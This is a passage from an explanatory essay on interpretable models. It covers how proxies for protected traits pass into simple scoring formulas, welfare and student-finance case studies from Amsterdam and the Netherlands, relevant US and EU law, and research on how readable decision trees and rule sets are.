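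To find this kind of error, a hospital would have to look beyond the formula and ask what its staff do differently when they see each feature in a patient, even if the feature's weight looks sensible. It could then compare hospitals that treat asthma patients differently, provided their patients are otherwise similar. *Reflection on modern methods* recommends checking whether the data fit the independencies that a causal diagram implies, and estimating how much an unmeasured confounder could have distorted the result. A randomised trial would give the clearest answer, but doctors cannot ethically withhold intensive care from asthma patients to improve a formula. An employment agency with too few places on a training course, however, could allocate them by lottery.

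Editing the model can make the remaining errors harder to find. If experts correct only the weights that surprise them, any wrong weights that remain will match what they expected.

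## Can a model that never sees a protected trait still act on it?

The Austrian formula had a visible negative weight for women, so anyone could object to it. Most lenders and public agencies avoid such objections by leaving out protected traits, such as sex and ethnicity, whose use in decisions is restricted by law. But the remaining features can still carry information about a missing trait, and a feature or combination of features that does this is called a proxy.

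Fagan (2025) gives the example of a lending algorithm that ignores race but turns down people who attended a particular high school, which may closely correlate with race. A school's name in a points table looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know who went there. Even a reader who knows cannot tell from the table how much of the school's weight reflects the school itself rather than race.

### Where the weight of the trait goes

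Suppose that, apart from noise, the number of late payments a borrower makes in every 100 instalments is

late payments = 10 + 1 × eastern school + 5 × minority

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The 5 need not mean that ethnicity itself affects repayment. Minority borrowers may have less wealth to fall back on, for example, and the lender doesn't record wealth.

The lender now deletes the minority column and fits the model again. What happens to the other weight follows from two lines of algebra. Write the original formula with x for the feature that stays and a for the trait, and let the second line be the best linear prediction of the trait from the feature:

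outcome = β₀ + β_x × x + β_a × a

a = c + δ × x + a remainder uncorrelated with x

Substituting the second line into the first gives

outcome = (β₀ + β_a × c) + (β_x + β_a × δ) × x + a remainder uncorrelated with x

So least squares gives x the weight β_x + β_a × δ. If 80% of the eastern school's former pupils belong to the minority, compared with 20% of everyone else, δ is 0.6. The school's weight becomes 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4, and the lender publishes

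late payments = 11 + 4 × eastern school

Three of the four points for the school reflect ethnicity, but the formula doesn't show this. If the school itself added 4 late payments and ethnicity added none, the lender would publish the same formula.

With several features, the deleted trait's weight is spread over all of them. The new model is equivalent to the old one with the trait replaced by the best linear guess at it from the other features. If that guess is good, deleting the column changes the predictions very little. (In a logistic model the algebra holds only approximately, but the same thing happens.)

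### Estimate with the trait, then neutralise it

Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), distinguish two effects of race on a prediction. The direct effect comes from using race itself, like the 5 points in the first formula. The proxy effect comes from using features that correlate with race, like the 3 points hidden in the school's weight. They report that all commonly used predictive algorithms exclude race, and that many also exclude correlates such as employment and education.

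Their correction seems odd at first, because it puts race back in. The developer fits the model with race included, so that the other features get their own weights and no longer stand in for it. When making predictions, the developer then gives everybody the same value for race. If half of the applicants belong to the minority, the lender's formula becomes

late payments = 10 + 1 × eastern school + 5 × 0.5 = 12.5 + 1 × eastern school

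If half of the applicants also went to the eastern school, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Applicant | Average late payments, also predicted with the trait | Predicted without the trait | Predicted with the trait neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, eastern school | 16 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Minority, other school | 15 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Majority, eastern school | 11 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Majority, other school | 10 | 11 | 12.5 |
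| Gap between the groups' averages | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Deleting the trait narrows the gap from 5.6 to 2.4, while neutralising it narrows the gap to 0.6, and the remaining 0.6 comes from the school's own effect. Deletion also puts majority applicants from the eastern school at a new disadvantage. They make 11 late payments on average, but the formula predicts 15 because most of their classmates belonged to the minority.

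Neutralising the trait makes predictions less accurate. Leaving noise aside, the average squared error is 4 when the trait is left out of the model and 6.25 when it is neutralised. The lender must also know every past borrower's ethnicity and be allowed to use it in fitting the model. And the correction removes only the effect captured by the model's weight on ethnicity. If the eastern school's own weight of 1 reflects another, unrecorded disadvantage, the effect of that disadvantage remains in the predictions.

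### Searching a formula for proxies

A reader might suspect one school, but a linear model with 90 features contains far too many combinations to check by eye. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, developed a method that searches them all. It considers every component of the model, meaning any sum of its terms in which each term counts fully, partly or not at all:

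component = s₁ × weight₁ × feature₁ + s₂ × weight₂ × feature₂ + …

where each s is between 0 and 1. For each component, two numbers matter:

association = squared correlation between the component and the trait

influence = variance of the component / variance of the model's output

A component counts as a proxy if its correlation with the trait and its effect on the score both exceed thresholds that the auditor sets. A component that correlates with the trait but hardly affects the score is therefore not a proxy.

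The search has to cover combinations because features that are harmless alone can reveal the trait together. Yeom and colleagues describe a feature that has no correlation with the trait, but adding it to another feature reproduces the trait exactly. It cancels noise in the other feature, as the heartbeat sensor did in the measurement of a brain signal. An auditor who checked features one by one would pass it.

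For a given level of association, the method looks for the component with the most influence. The exact version of this problem can be hard to solve, so the method also has an approximate version that overestimates influence. The approximate version can raise false alarms, but if it finds nothing, the model has no proxy above the thresholds. The searches took less than a second on each of two crime data sets.

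One data set came from the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. Yeom and colleagues had no access to the model, so they trained a linear substitute on its eight inputs. The substitute reproduced about 80% of the variation in the scores. Among 290,085 Black and white people, the proxies they found for race were weak and came mostly from one feature, gang membership. If an auditor accepts that feature as justified, no remaining proxy has an association with race above 0.033.

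This result is reassuring for a short model, but the substitute may have missed proxies in the original, and an association of 0.033 is still a correlation of 0.18. The inputs also included previous arrests, and the search cannot show whether the police arrested Black and white people equally often for the same behaviour.

Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 features, none of which directly measured race. The single feature most closely tied to a community's racial composition had an association of 0.73 with it. A combination of 58 features had an association of 0.85 and accounted for a substantial part of the model's output, with an influence of 0.34. The model's predictions were also more closely associated with racial composition than the actual crime rates were, at 0.65 compared with 0.48.

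Another component had an influence of 14.5, meaning its variance was 14.5 times that of the final predictions. Other terms cancelled most of it. Removing a suspicious feature from such a model achieves little, because related features can form a proxy that is nearly as strong.

Finding a proxy doesn't settle whether its use is wrong. Yeom and colleagues treat any association with the trait as suspect and leave it to people to decide which features are justified. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) surveyed competing definitions and found that some depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on what the model's makers intended. Two auditors with the same formula and data could therefore reach different verdicts on the eastern school.

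### Leaving the trait out can widen the gap

In the lender's example, deleting the trait at least moved the groups closer together. Deleting it can also move them further apart, as the law professor Talia Gillis shows in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) with an example about college attendance. Suppose ability is equally common in both groups and able people default less often. The lender can't observe ability, but it knows who went to college, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants.

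In this invented example, the minority makes up 20% of borrowers, and half of each group is able. Able people have a 5% risk of default and the others have a 15% risk, so both groups average 10%. All able people in the majority go to college, but only half of the able people in the minority do. Nobody else goes.

A model that uses only college attendance predicts a 5% default risk for people who went and about 14% for people who didn't. Its average prediction is 9.5% for the majority and 11.8% for the minority, although the two groups default equally often. A model that also uses ethnicity can learn that not having gone to college is a weaker sign of risk in the minority. It predicts 11.7% for minority borrowers who didn't go, and its average prediction is 10% for both groups.

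Gillis also tested how well the other features reveal a missing trait. She used mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and added simulated defaults. She then trained machine-learning models on 2,000 applicants with more than 40 features each. The other features predicted whether applicants were above the median age well enough to rank a random older applicant above a random younger one 84% of the time. The figure for marital status was 90%.

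American credit law prohibits lenders from discriminating on a protected trait such as race, even if it helps to predict default. When Gillis removed race and the ten features most closely correlated with it from a model's inputs, the predicted risks of white and minority applicants still differed.

The exercise shows what can happen but doesn't measure the gaps at real lenders. Gillis based the simulated defaults on which applications lenders had rejected, so the defaults may reproduce any prejudice in those decisions. Her hypothetical lender also used a random forest, which can combine dozens of features in ways that a points table with five rows can't. In her comparison, a linear model with four features made predictions that were much less spread out. A short formula may therefore produce smaller gaps between groups simply because it distinguishes less between people. But the college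 example needs only one feature, and Gillis illustrates it with ordinary linear regression.

Removing every proxy for a protected trait is impractical. A postcode is the standard example of a proxy for race, but it also contains information about the local property market, which affects whether borrowers default. Gillis argues that in most cases nobody can separate the two kinds of information. She wants regulators to test how a model affects different groups of borrowers instead of inspecting its inputs.

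### How simplification can turn disadvantage into bias

In these examples, the trait helped to predict the outcome from the start. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a model can make a trait useful when it was not useful before. They consider an institution that ranks applicants and admits the best, and they assume the following:

- An applicant's true value depends only on their features. Two applicants with the same features are equally good, whichever group they belong to.
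- One group is disadvantaged. The higher the value of a combination of features, the more common that combination is in the advantaged group relative to the disadvantaged one.
- Every combination occurs in both groups, and no two sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence.
- A simple rule puts applicants who match on certain features together, ignores their other features and gives them all their average value.

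Decision trees satisfy the last assumption because each leaf groups different people together, and so do lookup tables based on a few features. A points table does not strictly satisfy it, because its prediction for a combination of features may not be the average for that combination.

The first theorem is that for every simple rule, there is a more complex rule that, at every admission rate, admits applicants who are at least as good on average and includes at least as many from the disadvantaged group. At some admission rate, the more complex rule does strictly better on both. The second theorem is that if a rule ignores group membership and puts together applicants of different value, adding group membership makes it more accurate and reduces the disadvantaged group's share of places.

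In an example with invented numbers, a college values applicants at 3 if they have both good grades and a strong essay, 2 for good grades alone, 1 for a strong essay alone and 0 if they have neither. Half of the applicants come from poorly funded schools. Of these, 30% have good grades and 40% write strong essays. Among the other applicants, 70% have good grades and 60% write strong essays. Grades and essays are independent within each group. To simplify its procedure, the college stops reading essays.

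Before, two applicants with the same grades and essay had the same value. Now the college sees only good grades, and among applicants with good grades, those from well-funded schools average 2.6 while those from poorly funded ones average 2.4. A college that only wants the best students has acquired a reason to mark applicants down for their background. If it can admit a quarter of all applicants, the possible rules compare as follows:

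| Rule | Share of places for the disadvantaged group | Average value of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Good grades only | 30% | 2.54 |
| Good grades, well-funded schools first | 0% | 2.60 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with good grades and strong essays first, then others with good grades | 40% | 2.60 |
| Everyone ranked by grades and essays | 22% | 3.00 |

The third rule beats the first on both counts, as the theorem implies, but it does so by treating applicants from poorly funded schools differently from others with the same record. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that this is common practice for some kinds of disadvantage, but it may be illegal if the group is defined by ethnicity. The last rule, which uses all the information, admits fewer disadvantaged applicants than the simple rule. The same happens in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own example. So the theorem shows that some more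 complex rule would be fairer, not that every more complex rule would be.

Hiding group membership from the college does not remove the problem either. Suppose the college adds the applicant's home district to the model, and among applicants with good grades, 80% of those from one district went to poorly funded schools, compared with 20% elsewhere. The model would give the district a weight of −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12, although where applicants live has no effect on their value. The calculation is the same as for the lender's eastern school, except that the college created the trait's weight of −0.2 by dropping the essays.

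Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a real-world parallel in American rules that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial differences in callbacks increased after such rules came into force. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record relied more on race. That evidence concerns human decisions, however, and the theorem does not show how large the effect would be in a particular scoring system.

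### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam spent years trying to avoid these problems with a readable model called Smart Check, an explainable boosting machine with 15 features. It was meant to flag welfare applications that might contain errors, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more mistakes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, none of the features explicitly recorded protected traits such as gender or ethnicity, but the designers knew that some could act as proxies. A score above 0.56 sent an application to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

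The city trained the model on its own past investigations, so any prejudice in the caseworkers' judgements could pass into it. It then scored applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts recheck the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
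| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly investigated, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

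To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those of applicants with a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly investigated.

Other gaps widened. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the difference grew. So did the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Such conflicts are unavoidable when the groups' true rates differ, because the measures are linked:

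wrongly flagged share of the innocent = p / (1 − p) × w / (1 − w) × share of real cases caught

where p is the share of the group that deserves investigation and w is the share of flags that are wrong. The city's figures imply that p was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, if its labels were right. A model that caught half of the real cases in both groups and was wrong about a third of its flags in both would still wrongly flag 38% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 22% of innocent Dutch ones.

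From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and investigators were hardly more likely to find problems than under the old procedure.

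Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports has no clear explanation for the reversed bias.

The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city had consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the plan, and had spent hundreds of thousands of euros. It had published far more than most agencies do. But both times it discovered the bias by checking flagged applications and counting the mistakes in each group, a test that would have worked just as well on a black box.

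### A risk profile with three criteria

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a much simpler model for about a decade. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and the agency wanted to catch those who only pretended to have moved out. Its risk profile used students' type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents got higher scores and were more likely to receive a home visit.

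Each criterion sounds reasonable, and a short distance does make a false address more convenient. Ethnicity is not among the criteria, but if students with a migration background are more likely to attend vocational colleges or to find a room near their parents in the same city, the profile selects them more often even if they cheat no more than others.

In 2024, the consultancy PwC found that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and the education minister apologised. That November, the Dutch data protection authority called the selection discriminatory and unlawful, and the government said it would repay more than 10,000 students. Anyone at the agency could have read the whole profile in a few seconds, but to discover its effect, investigators had to find out who had been selected and where their families came from.

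### What readers can suspect and what they have to test

A simple model may use a proxy for a protected trait, but its readers can at least see where to look for one. Lighthouse Reports found that an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly on their fluency in Dutch, and a reader who saw fluency on a list of features would suspect it was a proxy for migration background. A short list of features is also easier to discuss with the people the model affects.

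An open formula also makes the tests easier. The method of Yeom and colleagues is fast because it works directly with the weights, whereas an earlier version for general classification models needed too much computation to use on real models at scale. Once an auditor has found a proxy in a linear formula, they can calculate exactly how each person's score would change without it.

An auditor who suspects that the school is standing in for ethnicity still has to check the data. The lender's formula, 11 + 4 × eastern school, could arise if the school itself makes the difference or if three of the four points come from ethnicity. To tell which is true, the auditor has to compare minority and majority borrowers from the same school. If both groups at the eastern school average 15 late payments, the formula is right to treat them alike. If minority borrowers there average 16 and majority borrowers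 11, the formula predicts too many late payments for the majority borrowers because of who their schoolmates are.

The auditor needs to know each borrower's ethnicity to make that comparison. An organisation that deletes this information to show its good intentions may make the test impossible. *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes a consensus that hiding race or sex from a model does not prevent discriminatory effects, and adds that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that the French social security agency had never audited its own model for bias.

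The auditor also needs outcomes, including those of people the model did not select. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. An agency that investigates only flagged applicants can count how many of them were innocent, which is enough for the measure Amsterdam chose. But it cannot calculate what share of all innocent applicants it flagged, because it doesn't know how many of the others were innocent. Investigating a small random sample of unflagged applicants would let the agency estimate that share, but it would also mean bothering people nobody suspected.

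Even with perfect records, it is hard to test whether a model treats small groups fairly. A difference of 4 percentage points in mistaken flags, about what Amsterdam's first model showed, could easily arise by chance between two groups of 100 applicants each. The groups for which the sparse additive models did worst had only dozens or a few hundred members. And if the recorded outcomes come from biased caseworkers, a model can pass every test by reproducing their judgements.

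### What American and European law require

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which includes basing a decision on a protected trait, and disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a simple rule. As Yeom and colleagues recount, the Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma for promotion, although the diploma had little to do with competence in the new job. The court held that this discriminated against Black employees.

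Leaving the trait out of a model mainly protects its owner against claims of disparate treatment. In 2019, the federal housing department proposed that lenders could also defend against disparate impact claims by showing that their algorithm did not rely on close proxies for protected traits. Gillis considers the proposal confused, and the department dropped it from the final rule in 2020. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest possible priority. Workers can still bring these claims against employers on their own, because an order cannot repeal a statute, but they can expect less help from the government.

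EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact. A neutral criterion that puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including registration with the European Commission. Those duties are not yet in force for most such systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

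Data protection law makes it harder to test for bias. Amsterdam could not give Lighthouse Reports its records of individual applicants, so the journalists sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned only totals for each group. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, makes an exception that allows developers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias.

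## When does a tree or rule set become too large to follow?

Many decision trees and rule sets are far longer than the Dutch student-finance agency's three criteria. Lipton's two tests for trees suggest that how long is too long depends partly on whether readers want to follow a single case or understand the whole model.

Suppose a hospital uses a full tree of depth 10, in which every path consists of ten yes-or-no questions. The tree has 2^10 = 1,024 leaves. A nurse who wants the prediction for one patient answers ten questions and can ignore the other 1,013. (She still may not know the reason for the prediction, because some of her ten answers may have made no difference.)

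Understanding how the hospital's tree treats patients in general takes much more work. To find out whether it ever predicts a return for people under 50 with no admissions, a reader has to check every branch such a person could reach. To make sure that being older never lowers a patient's predicted risk, the reader may have to compare up to 523,776 pairs of leaves. Writing the tree out as rules doesn't help, because that produces 1,024 rules with ten conditions each.

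### How a simple comparison becomes a staircase

A large tree can hide a very simple relation. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose income exceeds their debt. A linear model can express this in one line: approve if income − debt is above 0. An ordinary decision tree can't, because each of its questions compares a single feature with a fixed number. The best it can do with four leaves is an approximation:

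- Income below 25,000: refuse.
- Otherwise, debt below 50,000: approve.
- Otherwise, income below 75,000: refuse.
- Otherwise: approve.

On a chart of income against debt, the correct boundary is a diagonal line, but the tree's boundary is a staircase. The tree wrongly refuses an applicant with an income of 70,000 and a debt of 55,000, and wrongly approves one with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 45,000. If incomes and debts are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100,000, the tree is wrong about one applicant in eight.

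More leaves make the steps smaller, but the error falls slowly. Each leaf covers a rectangle on the chart. If the diagonal runs through a rectangle for a share s of its length, the leaf gives the same answer on both sides of the line, so it is wrong about at least s²/2 of all applicants. These shares add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when they are equal. For a tree with L leaves,

smallest possible error = L × (1/L)² / 2 = 1 / (2L)

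| Leaves | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.1% |

A reader of the tree with 50 leaves would see 49 thresholds, none of which means anything by itself. They might conclude that the lender has a complicated policy, or that something important happens at an income of 34,000.

Sheh and Monteath (2026) use the same diagonal boundary as an example in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*. They write that a tree "shatters" this simple concept into many rules that are no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network. This is slightly overstated, since anyone who plotted the 49 thresholds would soon notice the diagonal. But such a plot is harder to make when the tree also splits on eight other features.

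A developer who suspects that the relation between income and debt matters can add "income minus debt" as a feature, and then one question is enough. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, propose a more general remedy, in which each question can use a curve instead of a single threshold. One question can then separate both very low and very high values from those in between. On a small artificial data set, their tree needed two questions where an ordinary tree needed six. Another version allows questions about two features at once, which could handle income and debt in one step. These trees are smaller, but readers have to study a curve or a two-dimensional map at every question, so the trees are not as much easier to read as the drop in questions suggests.

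Trees can also grow because the same questions have to be repeated on different branches. Suppose a rule set predicts a return if a patient meets any one of five rules, each with two conditions, and all ten conditions are different. A tree that checks the rules one after another needs 62 questions to make the same predictions, because a patient can fail a rule at either condition, and each failure must lead to its own copy of the remaining rules. The number of questions therefore depends partly on the format, not just on the complexity of what the model has learned.

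### Experiments on format, depth and length

The format also affects how well people can use a model. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four formats: binary trees, ordinary rules, "oblique" rules and decision tables. Conditions in oblique rules can combine several features, as "income exceeds debt" does. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions so that exactly one entry applies to each case.

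*Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022) reports that 51 participants had to classify cases, check whether a model agreed with a statement and decide whether two models were equivalent. Those who used tables were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident, and most participants found tables the easiest to use.

These results may not apply to everyone. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) points out that all the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. *RuleMatrix* (2018) notes that other studies disagree that tables are the best format. Tables also become impractical with many features, since ten yes-or-no features already have 1,024 combinations.

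Piltaver and colleagues studied the size and shape of trees more directly. They gave 69 people, including novices and experts in data analysis, 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The participants classified cases, explained predictions, checked statements and looked for new information in the trees. The researchers recorded how long each answer took, whether it was correct and how difficult the participant found the question. Because everyone answered the same questions, the researchers could compare each person's results on different trees.

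The most important factor was how deep into the tree a person had to go to find the answer. Studies usually overlook this because they count all the leaves, including those irrelevant to the answer. Suppose two trees have eight leaves each. In the first, every path has three questions. In the second, each question sends half of the remaining patients straight to a leaf, so the average patient needs only about two questions, but the longest path has seven. A nurse might find the second tree easier for most patients but struggle with an unusual one.

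In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of decision trees, logistic models and small neural networks, and to say how an output would change if an input changed. People were less accurate when they had to carry out more operations.

A person can follow one case through a very large tree because each case requires few operations. A tree of depth 10 requires ten comparisons per patient, whereas a linear formula with ten features requires ten multiplications and ten additions. The tree is easier by this measure, but nobody could keep all 1,024 of its leaves in mind. The number of operations is therefore a poor measure of how well people understand the model as a whole.

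*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage et al., 2019) tested how people performed when rule sets were longer, repeated terms, or introduced new concepts that participants first had to learn. For example, a hospital's rule set might define "frail" as being over 80 and living alone, then use the word in several rules. New concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did. So a developer who shortens the rules by inventing names for combinations of features may make them harder to use, at least for people who haven't learned the names yet.

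### Predicting an algorithm from its behaviour

People can sometimes predict what very complicated algorithms will do without seeing how they work. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of the algorithms, with no information about how it worked. After practice questions with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

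Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm only if its underlying concept is available (it comes to mind easily), compact (people think of it as one thing) and aligned (the algorithm applies it as people would). Participants were right 85% of the time on average when the concept met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

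The simplicity of an algorithm's calculation had little effect on how predictable it was. One of the predictable algorithms ranked posts by writing quality, as judged by a large language model. Two of the unpredictable ones ranked posts by the number of first-person pronouns and by the share of punctuation marks that were commas. Prediction accuracy was almost 80% for the hardest algorithm that met all three conditions, compared with about 62% for the easiest of the others.

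The participants saw only rankings and had to discover the pronoun-counting formula themselves, so their results don't show that it is hard to follow. Those who discovered the formula and described it fully were right in 97.5% of their predictions. If Popowski and colleagues had told everyone to count the pronouns, most people could probably have predicted the ranking very well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people learn from an algorithm's behaviour than of how they read an open model.

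Part of the difference between 85% and 54% also comes from the study's design. Popowski and colleagues added random noise to the ranking to make some algorithms fail the alignment condition, and nobody can predict random noise, however familiar the underlying concept is. Their stronger evidence comes from algorithms without noise that most people still could not predict, such as the pronoun count.

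Some participants predicted well for the wrong reasons. One person ranked shorter posts higher and was right 87% of the time, but the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose algorithm counted pronouns, scored nearly perfectly by ranking posts of certain ages lower. Overall, 8% of participants were at least 80% accurate even though their description of the algorithm had little or nothing to do with how it worked.

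Correlated features are a problem for any test of simulatability, because people with false beliefs about a model can still predict it correctly if they see only cases in which the features move together. In the data that Popowski and colleagues used, ranking by likes and ranking by retweets gave the same answer for every pair they compared, so a tester could not have learned which of the two a participant thought the model used, however many such questions they asked. The tester would need some posts with many likes and few retweets.

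### Is seven a limit?

Rudin's argument for sparsity relies on the idea that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. The idea goes back to a 1956 essay by the psychologist George Miller, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. If this number were a limit for models, a developer could refuse to publish any tree with more than nine leaves.

People don't have to memorise a model that is in front of them. A clerk can add up a points table with 20 rows by remembering only the current total. But comparing two leaves on opposite sides of a tree may require remembering all the conditions that lead to each, so the reader may have to remember more even if the tree has fewer parts than the table.

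It is also unclear what counts as a single item to remember. Popowski and colleagues mention the finding that chess experts remember positions better than novices because they see groups of pieces as single units. Similarly, a doctor may think of five symptoms as one disease, while a patient has to remember each symptom separately. Popowski and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious number of features at which an algorithm becomes too complicated to understand.

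Shorter rules aren't necessarily more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered the same or a similar number of cases. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. In this and related experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 plausibility judgements. They had no general preference for short rules, and on two of the four topics they tended to prefer the longer ones.

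Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish a model's plausibility from its comprehensibility, which they judge by how few mistakes people make when applying the model to new cases. Their experiments show that people may accept a rule because its extra conditions sound convincing. They discuss one possible explanation, the conjunction fallacy, which is the tendency to consider two things together more likely than one of them alone. The experiments don't show that long rules are easier to use, because participants never had to apply them.

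A fixed limit on leaves or rules would leave out most of what makes a model hard to use. It could exclude a long points table that clerks use without difficulty and allow a short rule set full of unfamiliar concepts. A hospital could learn more by giving its own staff the tree and some typical questions, and counting their mistakes. If the staff will need to judge the whole tree, some questions should be about the whole tree as well as single patients.

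### Language models as stand-in readers

Such tests take time and money, so some researchers now use language models instead of people. They give the model an explanation of a classifier and check how well it predicts the classifier's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model can often score well without using the explanation.

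Poché and colleagues' classifiers sorted texts, for example by a person's occupation or by whether a film review was positive. A language model can do this sorting itself, so the researchers chose test cases that the classifier got right half the time. A language model that always gave the correct answer would then agree with the classifier on 50% of cases. On several data sets, language models given only a description of the task, with no explanations or examples, agreed with it more than 70% of the time. They must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes as the classifier, presumably because the same texts confuse both.

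Adding explanations usually made only a small difference. When the category names were hidden, an explanation could earn a high score just by revealing which category was which. In one test, Poché and colleagues used "explanations" that only named the predicted category, and these scored higher than all the real methods.

The language models in this study had at most 15 billion parameters, and Poché and colleagues say that larger ones may behave differently. They also don't claim that the explanations had no effect on the models' predictions. But the problem is likely to affect tests of trees and rule sets too. If a language model correctly predicts that a tree will flag a patient with six admissions, the prediction may be based on the tree or just on an expectation that such patients tend to return.

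Human participants can take the same shortcut. A doctor asked what a tree predicts may answer with her own opinion about the patient. Tests are more informative if they include cases where the tree's prediction is surprising, since only someone who has followed the tree is likely to get those right. Even then, a language model's success may be weak evidence that people can follow the tree, because the model doesn't get tired or lose its place in a long series of questions.

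### How small can a good tree be?

Defenders of simple models can reply that people rarely need a tree with 1,024 leaves, because the usual algorithms often grow larger trees than necessary. Rudin and others argue that if an algorithm optimizes the whole tree instead, a handful of leaves is often enough to match a black box on structured data. The three rules that matched COMPAS are the best-known example.

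This is a good reason to try a small tree first, but re-arrest is an unusually favourable example. No model predicts it very well, so a small tree loses little accuracy compared with a more complex model. Even Chang and colleagues' generalized additive models (GAMs) ranked defendants correctly only about 74% of the time. For pneumonia deaths, the readable model that Caruana and colleagues recommended was a GAM with dozens of curves rather than a small tree.

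Upadhya and Cohen report that their trees were smaller and predicted better than ordinary trees on a range of data sets. Single thresholds therefore seem to miss useful patterns in some real data, as they do in the example of a lender who compares income with debt. In that example, an algorithm that adds a penalty of 0.01 per leaf would produce a tree with seven leaves. Readers could easily follow the tree, but it would be wrong about 7% of applicants, and readers would have no way of knowing that a single comparison of income with debt makes no mistakes.

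Upadhya and Cohen write that algorithms for finding the best tree typically scale poorly to large data sets and often require developers to convert numbers into yes-or-no features beforehand. Speed is becoming less of a problem, at least for approximate methods such as PRAXIS.

The choice of yes-or-no features still matters. If a hospital's developer gives the algorithm "over 65" as its only age feature, the best tree may be very small and quite accurate. Its readers would conclude that risk rises at 65, even if risk stays flat until 80.

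## Does a short rule or path give the reason for a decision?

People who can apply a small model correctly may still give the wrong reason for its prediction. If a patient asks why a hospital expects her to be readmitted, reading out the rule or path that applied to her may leave out a condition that affected the prediction or include one that didn't.

### Hidden conditions in rule lists

Suppose the hospital uses this rule list:

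1. If the patient has had three or more admissions, predict a return.
2. Else if the patient is under 50, predict no return.
3. Else if the patient lives alone, predict a return.
4. Else predict no return.

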